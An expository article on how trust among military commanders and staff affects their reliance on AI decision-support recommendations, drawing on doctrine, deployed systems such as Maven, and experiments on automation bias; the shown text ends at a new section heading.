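# Trust between commanders and staff in the use of AI recommendations

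## How a headquarters decides and where AI advice enters

Military commanders base most of their decisions on other people's work. Officers collect reports, judge what the enemy is doing, draft alternative plans and write the orders that carry the chosen plan to the troops. A growing share of this work passes through decision-support systems, software that offers assessments or recommendations for a human to accept or reject. Usually an analyst reads a recommendation on a screen and passes it to an officer, who passes it to the commander. Whether anyone checks the recommendation along the way, and whether the headquarters above lets the resulting decision stand, depends on how much these people trust the software and one another.

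### Commanders, staffs and echelons

A US Army company has about 100 to 200 soldiers. Several companies make a battalion, several battalions a brigade, and several brigades a division of well over 10,000. A corps commands two or more divisions. Each of these levels has its own commander and is called a command echelon. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance from the Army's vice chief of staff, describes the division as the principal tactical echelon.

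The commander alone decides. The staff are the officers who gather information, prepare options and draft orders, and they act in the commander's name. From battalion upwards, they work in numbered sections (2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for supply), and a chief of staff or executive officer coordinates them.

Under the U.S. Army's doctrine manual ADP 6-0, *Mission Command* (2019), commanders can delegate authority to subordinates and staff officers, but not responsibility. An intelligence officer who passes on a wrong target answers to the commander, and the commander answers for the strike. Software is not part of that chain of responsibility. Even Nichols (2026), who wants the Pentagon to organise AI agents into units under human commanders, grants in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that ordering a person into a position creates answerability but ordering an agent does not.

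### From information to an order

US Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process, a seven-step procedure set out in FM 5-0, a manual the Army announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Its central product is the course of action, one of the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander to choose from. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks for which governments and companies have proposed AI decision support, and most of the seven steps match a task on that list.

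| Step | What people do | Software proposed or on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order arrives from above; the staff collects maps, reports and estimates | Summaries of news coverage, supply monitoring |
| 2. Mission analysis | The staff works out tasks, limits and the enemy's likely plan; the commander gives guidance | Maps of friendly and enemy forces, early warning |
| 3. Course-of-action development | The staff drafts alternative plans | Generated courses of action, pairing of targets with weapons |
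| 4. Course-of-action analysis | The staff war-games each plan, with an officer playing the enemy | Automated criticism of plans ("red-teaming") |
| 5. Comparison | The staff weighs the plans and recommends one | Estimates of each plan's chance of success |
| 6. Approval | The commander chooses, changes or rejects | None |
| 7. Orders production | The staff writes the order, and subordinate headquarters start planning in turn | None |

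The entries in the last column do not all deserve the same trust. A map of detected vehicles can be wrong, but someone can send a drone to check it. A plan's estimated chance of success is much harder to test, and Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics have ever been adequately validated. They also worry that when a product built on a large language model offers one chat window for everything from identifying enemy units to writing plans, users will apply it to tasks nobody has tested it on.

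The seven steps can take days when done in full. The U.S. Army now tells its officers that constant observation and more lethal weapons are shrinking the time they have to decide, which is much of the software's appeal. Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian weapons-development analyst, told ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news outlet, that AI can filter and rank intelligence and then give analysts and commanders a decision package prepared in advance. This saves time by merging several steps into one, but it may also remove the war-game, where a staff would normally discover that a plan does not work.

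Desk work in a ministry follows a similar but less formal process. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) divides a Pentagon staff officer's job into requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and implementation, and treats all five as candidates for automation. Canter worries that if too much were automated, the agency would lose its chain of human accountability and its staff would get worse at critical thinking.

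### Mission command and mutual trust

Mission command is the doctrine in which superiors state the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose how to achieve it. It descends from Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. The U.S. Army justifies it on the grounds that no one person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision, and that the leader on the spot often understands the battle better than the headquarters does. The Army's manual gives the example of Ulysses Grant, who in April 1864 told William Sherman which Confederate army to break up, left the method to him and asked only to see his plan early. Sherman replied within days with a plan that restated Grant's purpose in his own words.

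The manual names seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commander's intent is the short statement of purpose and desired end state from which the staff develops its courses of action. Mutual trust is the confidence that superiors and subordinates, or commanders and staff, have in each other's competence and good faith. Subordinates use their initiative more readily when they believe that the commander trusts them and will stand behind the outcome. Commanders delegate more to people whose judgement they trust, and they should weigh the level of trust, among other factors, when deciding how tightly to control an operation.

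Trust of this kind grows slowly through shared training, shared hardship and personal example. The U.S. Army allows one exception, for large-scale combat, where units move between headquarters so quickly that commanders and staffs have to assume a basic level of competence in people they have never met. Software has no obvious counterpart to a person's character and commitment, so its record is the only reason to believe it.

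Under the doctrine, participants in planning should also feel free to contradict people of higher rank without fear of reproach. A captain needs that freedom to tell a general that the general's favourite program has got something wrong, but may not always have it. According to an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lack of trust and a risk aversion bred by bureaucracy are obstacles to mission command in garrison, and rewriting the doctrine is unlikely to be enough to remove them.

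### What is in use in late 2026

The most important system on the American side is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines intelligence and manages targets. It draws on object detection in drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon has raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A Pentagon official said that about 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which took place between those two dates. That is about 340 targets a day across all the headquarters involved.

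Maven is also spreading to more levels of command. Since 1 October 2026, authorised personnel at any echelon of the covered Marine Corps commands have been able to have accounts, as Vincent reported. A battalion and the headquarters far above it can therefore look at the same picture where their access allows. The Coast Guard wants the system too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This consolidation may leave an officer who doubts Maven with fewer independent systems to check it against.

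GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, is a portal to commercial chatbots (Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok) for office work and other tasks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives an official count of 1.7 million users among 3 million personnel, with about 500,000 of them using generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the next day, gives a higher official figure. The department plans to extend the commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them closer to operational planning.

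The Army's own project, Next Generation Command and Control, is meant to replace separate command programs with shared data and applications. III Armored Corps was receiving the baseline version in September 2026, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. There are no comparable numbers for Ukraine. Dolintse told ArmyInform that combat units very probably use some elements of AI headquarters software already, and that the details stay secret so the enemy cannot exploit them.

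The American figures count users, money and targets. None of them shows how often an officer looked at a recommendation and turned it down.

### One recommendation on its way up

Suppose a division's drone films the edge of a wood during a battle. A detection model marks a shape under the trees as a rocket launcher, with 82 percent confidence, and the software proposes an artillery battery to hit it. People have shaped this recommendation before anyone in the division reads it, because somebody chose the minimum confidence at which the model shows a detection.

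An analyst in the intelligence section sees the mark first and can confirm it, relabel it as a lorry, ask for another drone pass or dismiss it. The analyst may well be the last person to watch the video itself.

Once an analyst has confirmed a target, it goes to the staff sections. The intelligence chief and the officers who plan artillery fire compare it with the commander's priorities, look for civilians and friendly troops nearby, and take legal advice where they need it. They can change the weapon or the timing, send the target back with a question, or drop it. Their briefing might not include the figure of 82 percent.

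The commander, or an officer delegated to decide, then hears a short account and approves, delays or refuses. There is rarely time to examine the model, so the commander has to judge whether the person giving the briefing is reliable. The most useful question may be who has looked at the video.

The corps headquarters above is formally involved only in some cases, such as when the strike exceeds the division's authority or needs the corps's own rockets. It can then approve, amend or refuse the strike. Otherwise the division decides. But if both headquarters use the same system, the corps staff can see the same mark on the map, and there is no technical barrier to a corps commander telephoning the division about it.

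If three people check a model's output in turn and each independently catches half of the errors, only one error in eight gets through, but if the second and third simply rely on the first, half get through. Trust between colleagues lets a headquarters work fast, since nobody can redo everyone else's work, but it also lets a mistake pass upwards and look better supported at each stage. A mistake in a machine-written course of action can pass upwards in the same way and is harder to catch, because there is no video to look at and the staff will only ever see one of the competing plans carried out.

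### Terms for trust and its failures

Calibrated trust is reliance on an adviser, human or machine, that matches how often it is right in the task at hand. That accuracy can change with the setting. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognise flooded buildings from images of Houston and would not necessarily work on Russian or German landscapes. Similarly, an analyst might sensibly accept most of a detector's finds in open desert but re-examine nearly all of them in forest.

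Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It causes two types of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when the analyst overlooks a second launcher in plain view because the software left it unmarked. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when the analyst confirms the "launcher" while the video shows men unloading grain from it.

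Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. Canter lists both faults among the risks of automating staff work. ArmyInform reports that Dolintse expects commanders to trust and use a model less if they cannot follow its reasoning. That would count as aversion only if the model were at least as good as the staff, and for most planning tasks it is hard to see how a commander could know whether it is.

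Blind delegation is accepting or passing on a machine's recommendation without making the check that one's role requires. It overlaps with automation bias but can happen without any trust in the machine. For example, a tired major who thinks the software is poor may still forward its target, assuming someone else will check it. This is blind delegation even if the recommendation is correct.

Intrusive interference occurs when a superior redoes or overrules decisions that a subordinate has the authority to make. The U.S. Army quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who thought the advantage of constant personal intervention was "largely illusory" because a commander who takes over other people's work cannot finish his own. However, not all close control is interference. The Army expects tighter direction for operations such as air assaults and river crossings,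 where many units must coordinate their actions.

Daniels (2025) writes in *Mission Command* that, in doubtful cases, superiors should ask before stepping in whether their order was clear, whether they defined the end state and whether they explained the limits. They should act only if both sides can answer yes and the subordinate is still falling short. The exception is new and vital intelligence, which the superior must pass on and which may lead them to recommend or order a change. Daniels, an Air Force captain, also believes that digital connections strengthen the urge to meddle.

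This test leaves a gap when applied to AI advice. A corps commander whose software recommends something different from the division's plan has something new to consider, but it is not clear that a second machine's recommendation is intelligence in Daniels's sense.

The concepts of calibrated trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion come from research on people and machines. Much of that research studied pilots, control-room operators and forecasters, and the usual experiment pairs one person with one machine. Organisational psychology and military history have studied trust between superiors and subordinates separately, mostly without considering machines. Both bodies of research apply to AI advice in a headquarters, because a commander who relies on an analyst also relies, often unknowingly, on the model to whatever extent the analyst did.

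## Theories of how trust between people affects trust in a machine's advice

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish trust, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's recommendations. Either can occur without the other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds that employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting its right to direct them. Staff may therefore delegate blindly to a machine whether or not they trust it, and the commander sees the same target in both cases.

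### From trust in people to reliance on software

Most obviously, a commander who trusts the staff may accept whatever they bring, including software. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment fairly close to this situation, although it was set in a simulated university. The 157 participants played students who needed a course schedule and got one from a human adviser. Some advisers worked alone, some used an AI assistant to verify the schedule, and some had an AI that monitored the exchange and flagged mistakes unprompted. The adviser either made no mistake or overlooked an invalid course. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule, but participants still trusted the adviser less after a mistake. Neither the presence of an AI nor its role significantly affected whom they trusted.

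A commander listening to an intelligence officer is in a similar position and would presumably judge the officer, not the detection model. That is reasonable if the officer has a good record of spotting the model's mistakes. But a commander may trust an intelligence chief because of ten years of good assessments made without AI, which are weak evidence of that skill. The trust may carry over anyway, because the briefing looks much as it always did.

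Agreement probably makes this worse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research showing that people check an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Suppose a commander already expects an attack from the north, and a trusted officer and the software both predict one. These feel like three separate sources, but the officer and the software may both be relying on the same sensor.

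A commander who distrusts the staff is harder to predict. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that distrust of people pushes someone towards AI, which they see as more neutral or competent. The paper calls this mechanism deferred trust. The researchers gave 55 undergraduates in Colombia 30 factual, emotional and moral situations and asked whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students picked an adult 35 percent of the time and the chatbot 28 percent. Lower trust in priests, peers and adults predicted choosing the chatbot. The sample was small and the researchers didn't manipulate anyone's trust, so this is only a tentative association.

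Still, a military version is easy to imagine. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a fictional AI agent called "Niner+" that has trained alongside one battlegroup commander and learned how that commander thinks. A commander who had such an agent and a low opinion of the staff might at first ask it for second opinions, then begin to consult it before the staff.

Distrust of the staff could also spread to the machine. Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trusting AI* that people who give up control over a system also give up responsibility, which undermines accountability and creates reasons to distrust both the machine and the people using it. Whether a commander who distrusts the staff also distrusts the machine may depend on what the commander suspects. If officers seem to shade their reports to please their boss, the machine may look neutral by comparison,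 even if those same reports are in its data. If they seem careless, the commander has good reason to doubt the data they entered into the machine.

Staff officers have reasons to be careful about what they tell the commander. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but visible corrections did not make them trust the AI assistant more. An officer who expects the commander to react the same way has little to gain by saying that software caught an error in the staff's estimate. The officer may use the software without telling the commander, who then doesn't know there is any machine output to check.

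Other officers may do the opposite and use the machine to avoid blame. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* notes that organisational rules can give a machine's output authority even though the machine holds no office. If a headquarters requires a written reason for dropping a target that the software ranked highly, but none for passing it on, a nervous captain will pass it on. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is poor protection, since trust in their study depended on the human adviser, but the captain will act on their own expectations.

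If staff trust their commander, they should find it easier to report that a recommendation looks wrong. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that good staff officers "own" a problem as though the outcome affected them personally, because the commander's decision and soldiers' lives depend on their work. That attitude gives an officer a reason to recheck the machine's answer. This argument rests more on doctrine and professional experience than on experiments with AI. The kind of trust also matters. Believing that the commander won't punish bad news encourages officers to speak up, but those with great faith in the commander's judgement may keep quiet, especially if the commander likes the software.

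### The five trust points

During an exercise in 2020, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, then commander of the US XVIII Airborne Corps, asked about the corps's new targeting software, "How do I trust this system?" *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the London think tank the Royal United Services Institute, divides that question into five "trust points".

- Deployment trust concerns the purpose. Society, the armed forces and the individual user must each accept AI in the role, and allies may not agree on which roles are acceptable.
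- Data trust concerns the inputs. Armed forces can vet their own records, but open-source data is harder to vet and an enemy will try to plant false information in it.
- Process trust concerns how the system turns inputs into outputs. It extends to the people who feed the system, work beside it and receive its results.
- Output trust concerns whether to act on the result. It comes more easily for the position of one's own units, which someone can check, than for an enemy's intentions.
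- Organisational system trust concerns the headquarters around the software, including its structure, its checks and the way it divides authority.

Balis and O'Neill call the five points multiplicative, meaning that if trust at any one of them is zero, overall trust is zero. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, that a commander scores four points at 1 and data at 0 because the enemy has compromised the sensor feed. The average is 0.8 but the product is 0, and the product is the better guide because excellent processing cannot make up for planted data. Taken literally, though, the rule is severe, because five scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.59. Balis and O'Neill supply no scale and presumably don't expect anyone to do this calculation. Their useful claim is that strength at one point cannot make up for a complete absence of trust at another.

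The rule describes trust, and people's reliance on the system may not match their trust in it. High trust at all five points also does not show that the system deserves it. Balis and O'Neill think under-trust can be as risky as over-trust, but they also warn that people who receive an expert opinion, whether from a machine or a person, are more ready to agree than to doubt. Rank adds another problem at the output point, because some commanders, they note, respond to unwelcome intelligence by demanding new intelligence that supports what they already thought.

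Trust between colleagues matters most for process trust and organisational system trust. In 2022, Balis and O'Neill found that the few users of AI decision-support tools in British defence had high confidence in them, partly because they had helped to build the tools or knew the people who had. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust: the user trusts the developer and therefore the tool. In their example, which does not involve AI, the French Army's parachute regiments lost confidence in their parachutes when a machine began packing them. The army then insisted that the machine's supervisor jump with one of the machine-packed parachutes, chosen at random, which helped to restore confidence.

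The random choice was important because a supervisor free to pick could have inspected one parachute with special care. One safe landing reveals almost nothing about a machine that fails once in a thousand times, but the jump showed the soldiers that somebody who knew the machine well was willing to bet their life on it. Software developers rarely take a comparable risk, and Balis and O'Neill expect transitive trust to weaken as AI systems reach people who have never met the designers. Most of Maven's roughly 100,000 users presumably never have. The person vouching for the software to a commander is now more likely to be a staff officer, who may know it much less well than the supervisor knew the packing machine.

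### Why better software can lead to worse checking

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) restates the argument for a military audience. AI systems are too fast and complex for their operators to follow closely, and attention tends to wander when people monitor a display. Someone who has checked 200 correct outputs in a row also expects the next one to be correct, and skills may fade through disuse. Frequent failures keep users alert, but users of a very reliable system may have stopped checking its outputs by the time it fails.

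Dell'Acqua reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. As the AI gets better, people have less incentive to make an effort, so they let it replace the judgement it was meant to supplement. People using a high-performing algorithm can therefore get worse results than people using a weaker one. Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters. Those with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to the research institute Harvard D3.

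More accurate software lets more bad recommendations through only if users miss enough of the remaining errors to outweigh the improvement. The share of recommendations that are wrong and get through equals the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that users miss. In an invented example, a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its users miss 30 percent of the errors, so 3 of every 100 recommendations are errors that get through. If a new version is wrong only 5 percent of the time but users miss 70 percent of the errors, the number rises to 3.5.

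Halving a system's error rate lets more errors through only if the share that users miss more than doubles. That can happen only if users were catching more than half of the errors to begin with, so where checking was already poor, halving the error rate helps however lazy users become. The danger also fades when a system almost never fails, because there are very few errors left to miss.

A commander whose operations officer has been right for months will probably stop checking that officer's work, just as the officer may stop checking a reliable machine. If both stop checking, nothing in the briefing would alert the commander that the machine's advice had not been checked.

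### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a headquarters receives 1,000 machine recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The staff catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, so 20 reach the commander. A commander who checks independently catches half of those and lets 10 through, while one who relies on the staff's check catches a tenth and lets 18 through.

Independent checking therefore prevents eight more mistakes. But at six minutes each, checking all 1,000 recommendations takes 100 hours, which is more than four days without sleep or any other work. That comes to about twelve and a half hours for each extra mistake caught. Small changes in how people behave can alter the result considerably:

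| What the commander does | Share of errors the staff catches | Commander's time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the staff's check | 60% | Very little | 18 |
| Checks everything independently | 60% | 100 hours | 10 |
| Checks everything, and the staff relaxes | 20% | 100 hours | 20 |
| Checks only 100 recommendations that the staff marks as doubtful | 60% | 10 hours | 12 |

The result depends most on the commander's check being independent. The staff has already removed the easy errors, so the commander needs a different source or method to catch half of the rest. If the commander watches the same blurred video as the analyst, the catch rate could fall close to a tenth, and the 100 hours would achieve almost nothing.

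The third row shows what can happen if the staff works less hard because the commander is also checking. People often make less effort when they know somebody else is doing the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. If the staff's catch rate falls below 28 percent as a result, more errors get through than if the commander had relied on a diligent staff without checking.

In the fourth row, the staff marks 100 recommendations as doubtful, and 15 of the 20 remaining errors are among them. The commander catches half of those 15 and a tenth of the other five. This takes a tenth of the time needed to check everything and provides three-quarters of the benefit. It works only if officers know where their own check was weak and are willing to admit it, so their trust in the commander could save the commander dozens of hours.

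The number of bad recommendations also matters. If 5 were wrong instead of 50, the same 100 hours would prevent less than one mistake on average. The example also assumes that nobody rejects a good recommendation. If the commander wrongly rejected 2 percent of the 950 correct ones, the headquarters would lose 19 good recommendations to stop 8 bad ones. That might be an excellent tradeoff if the bad ones would have led to strikes on occupied houses, but a terrible one if the good ones identified rocket launchers about to fire.

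### Judging the whole headquarters instead of the model

Battle plans are much harder to test than a detector's finds, so nobody could give a figure such as 50 for a batch of them. Pfaff points out that they are often hard to judge even after the event, because a plan that failed may have been the best available and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, with a right answer that more data can help to find, while an enemy's intention is a mystery that more data may not settle.

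For mysteries, Pfaff proposes asking how well the people, models, data and procedures together fit the environment in which they have to work. This cognitive fit has three parts. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a longer study published by the US Army War College, opens with a scenario that shows what these parts would mean in practice. Sensors detect armoured vehicles in a valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack.

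Representational fit concerns whether the system detects relevant information and presents it accurately, intelligibly and without overwhelming people. Here, a model flags the odd formation, which a busy staff might have dismissed as noise. Inferential fit concerns whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context. The soldiers suspect a feint, or a screen protecting something valuable such as air defences. Adaptive fit concerns whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and change with new evidence. The soldiers have the model search for radio signals and supply vehicles, and the assessment changes as reports come in. Pfaff wants commanders and staffs to rate all three in every decision cycle and to watch for signs that their understanding is diverging from events.

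Pfaff also separates trust in people, which depends on their experience, expertise and reliability, from trust in tools, which depends on suitability and reliability. The process that joins people and tools is, for Pfaff, a third thing that has to work well. This draws on the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's study of physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where no single person or group produced the experimental results. The separation is useful in a headquarters because an excellent analyst and an excellent briefer can still mislead a commander if the analyst's doubts get lost between them, and testing the model would never reveal this.

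The weak point in judging plans by their fit is the lack of feedback. Pfaff compares a fighting force to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. But a wolf hunts for years, and the species survives the deaths of many wolves that hunted badly. A division may fight only one battle of a given kind, and afterwards it will be hard to tell good reasoning from luck. Pfaff proposes measures for each sort of fit, but anyone applying them to a plan will face much the same shortage of evidence that makes reliability hard to measure. Officers who fear blame may also rate the process too generously. Fit is probably a better standard for plans than reliability, but it is still hard to assess.

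### Acting on advice nobody can explain

Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that commanders may have to act on sound advice they cannot understand. They begin with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Ulysses Grant planned to leave his supply lines, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. William Sherman, one of his generals, predicted defeat but did as Grant ordered, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to put commanders in Sherman's position.

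Their argument has three steps. First, AI systems will find strategies that humans can't, because they can detect patterns in enormous datasets and learn by playing against themselves. Second, the more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to follow. They cite Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which experts first dismissed as a mistake. Third, asking for an explanation won't solve the problem, because a system can produce a comforting account that has little to do with its computation, and in battle there would be no time to check. A commander who insists on understanding a strategy before using it may therefore lose to an enemy who doesn't.

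Hill and Blair want to replace understanding with cross-checking as the basis for trust. Artillery units fire only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. Similarly, several independently developed AIs would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would gain trust if the AIs agreed on it. If they disagreed, a human would step in.

Pfaff doubts the lesson from Vicksburg. Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, and neither general had an independent way to estimate the plan's chances. One success cannot show whether the plan was brilliant or lucky. Move 37 is a doubtful precedent too, because a campaign plan has no track record like AlphaGo's. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited rematches, so AlphaGo's designers could establish how strong it was before it played anything strange.

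The artillery comparison has a similar problem, since a firing solution has a right answer and a plan may not. Several AIs trained on similar material could also agree because they share a mistake. Hill and Blair's procedure faces a further difficulty because independent advisers tend to disagree about plans as unorthodox as Grant's, which Sherman opposed. The procedure would send such a plan to a human, who by Hill and Blair's own account cannot understand it. They could reply that strong chess programs often agree on a move that baffles people, and that strong planning systems might do the same. That may be true, but someone would first have to show that the planning systems are strong, which is much harder than in chess.

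Wilcox and Metcalf object that the premises "may be invalid" in the near term. Experiments with a US theatre army's staff showed them that language models lacked reliable computation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Those experiments took place in 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since, so this objection is much weaker now. Shackelford and Lilly (2026), in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, disagree with Hill and Blair on more general grounds. They expect the Army's advantage to come from commanders who understand their tools and challenge their own assumptions, rather than from algorithms that generate optimal solutions.

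Better models would not remove the problem for the commander's subordinates. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that uncritical use of AI threatens the mutual trust, shared understanding and initiative on which mission command depends. Hill and Blair themselves say that Sherman knew and trusted Grant, who at least understood his own plan. A general acting on an unexplained recommendation can tell subordinates what the plan should achieve, but not why it should work. If a brigade finds that a bridge in the plan is down, its commander would have to ask the general whether the crossing was essential or only a diversion, and the general would have to ask the machine.

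## Experiments on whether military personnel follow AI advice

Four recent studies have tested whether military personnel, mostly trainee officers, are more likely to rely on software or to ignore it. Three of them compared a machine with a human adviser, and participants did not follow the machine significantly more readily in any of them. In the largest, they were less willing to act on the machine's information. But all four studies tested people who decided alone, and some of the published percentages are easy to misread.

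### Identifying aircraft with a second opinion

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024, reports the most detailed experiment. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from either a human or an AI. They expected reliance on AI to follow a curve, because people who know nothing about a technology tend to fear it, those who know a little overrate their understanding, and those who know a lot have learned where it fails. As expected, respondents with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced.

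Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets who took part with the 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

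Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In each, they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

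| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

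The two rows on wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The smaller percentages are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The larger ones are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, which about doubles them. They also come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. The larger figures are the better guide to how likely a young officer is to adopt a machine's mistake, and they put it at about one in twelve.

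### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the gap, though they accept that they can't prove it. The biggest obstacle is that the public answered in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets answered in 2025, after years of publicity about chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. But the original study's central finding was that familiarity with AI changes how far people rely on it. Because the two groups' survey dates don't overlap, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of the three years between the surveys.

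The comparison group also struggled with the task. Its practice score was 52 percent, and guessing between the two possible answers would get 50 percent right, which suggests that many of these people were guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so calling that over-reliance seems harsh. But practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against guessing as the explanation.

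Knowledge of AI did not predict these mistakes either, which counts against the training explanation. The cadets knew far more about AI than the public did. Thirty-three of the 236 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 25 of the original 9,000 respondents. If that knowledge protected them, better-informed people within each group should also have made fewer of these mistakes. They may have done so without the model detecting it, because the model tested for a straight-line relationship and Horowitz and Kahn had found a curved one.

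The cadets did respond to what they heard about an adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had finished its testing and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether it was an AI or a human hardly mattered (6.5 against 6.1 percent). The young members of the public responded significantly to neither. (The summary tables in the paper imply overall switching rates about twice as high, so the ratios are safer than the percentages.)

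A commander would want a staff officer to weigh an adviser's record. In this experiment, though, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. An officer who has only a supplier's word that a system has passed its tests could easily be in the same position as the participants.

### What counts as rejecting good advice

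The last row of the table appears to show that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as everyone else. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't reduce their algorithm aversion. The counts make this doubtful. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

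The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly before hearing the AI agree had nothing to switch, and so seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The number of rounds supports this reading. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have included AI advice. The reported 516 is so close that it must include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

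This could hide a real difference between the groups. If half the advice was right and people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets would have started with a mistake in about 59 of their 258 rounds with correct advice, and accepted the correction in about 29 of those 59, or half. The public would have accepted it after about 78 of 382 mistakes, or a fifth. These figures change a lot with the assumptions, so they are not estimates. But the nearly identical "aversion" rates are compatible with cadets being much better at accepting correction.

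The same definition leaves out a serious kind of error. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI agreed, the round didn't count as automation bias, because the cadet again had no reason to switch answers. In a headquarters, software that confirms an officer's mistake may do more harm than software that contradicts a correct judgement, because nothing prompts anyone to check again.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. Their experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no second chance to answer when no advice came and so could not show whether they would wait for a prompt before acting.

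### Approving strikes on a replica targeting system

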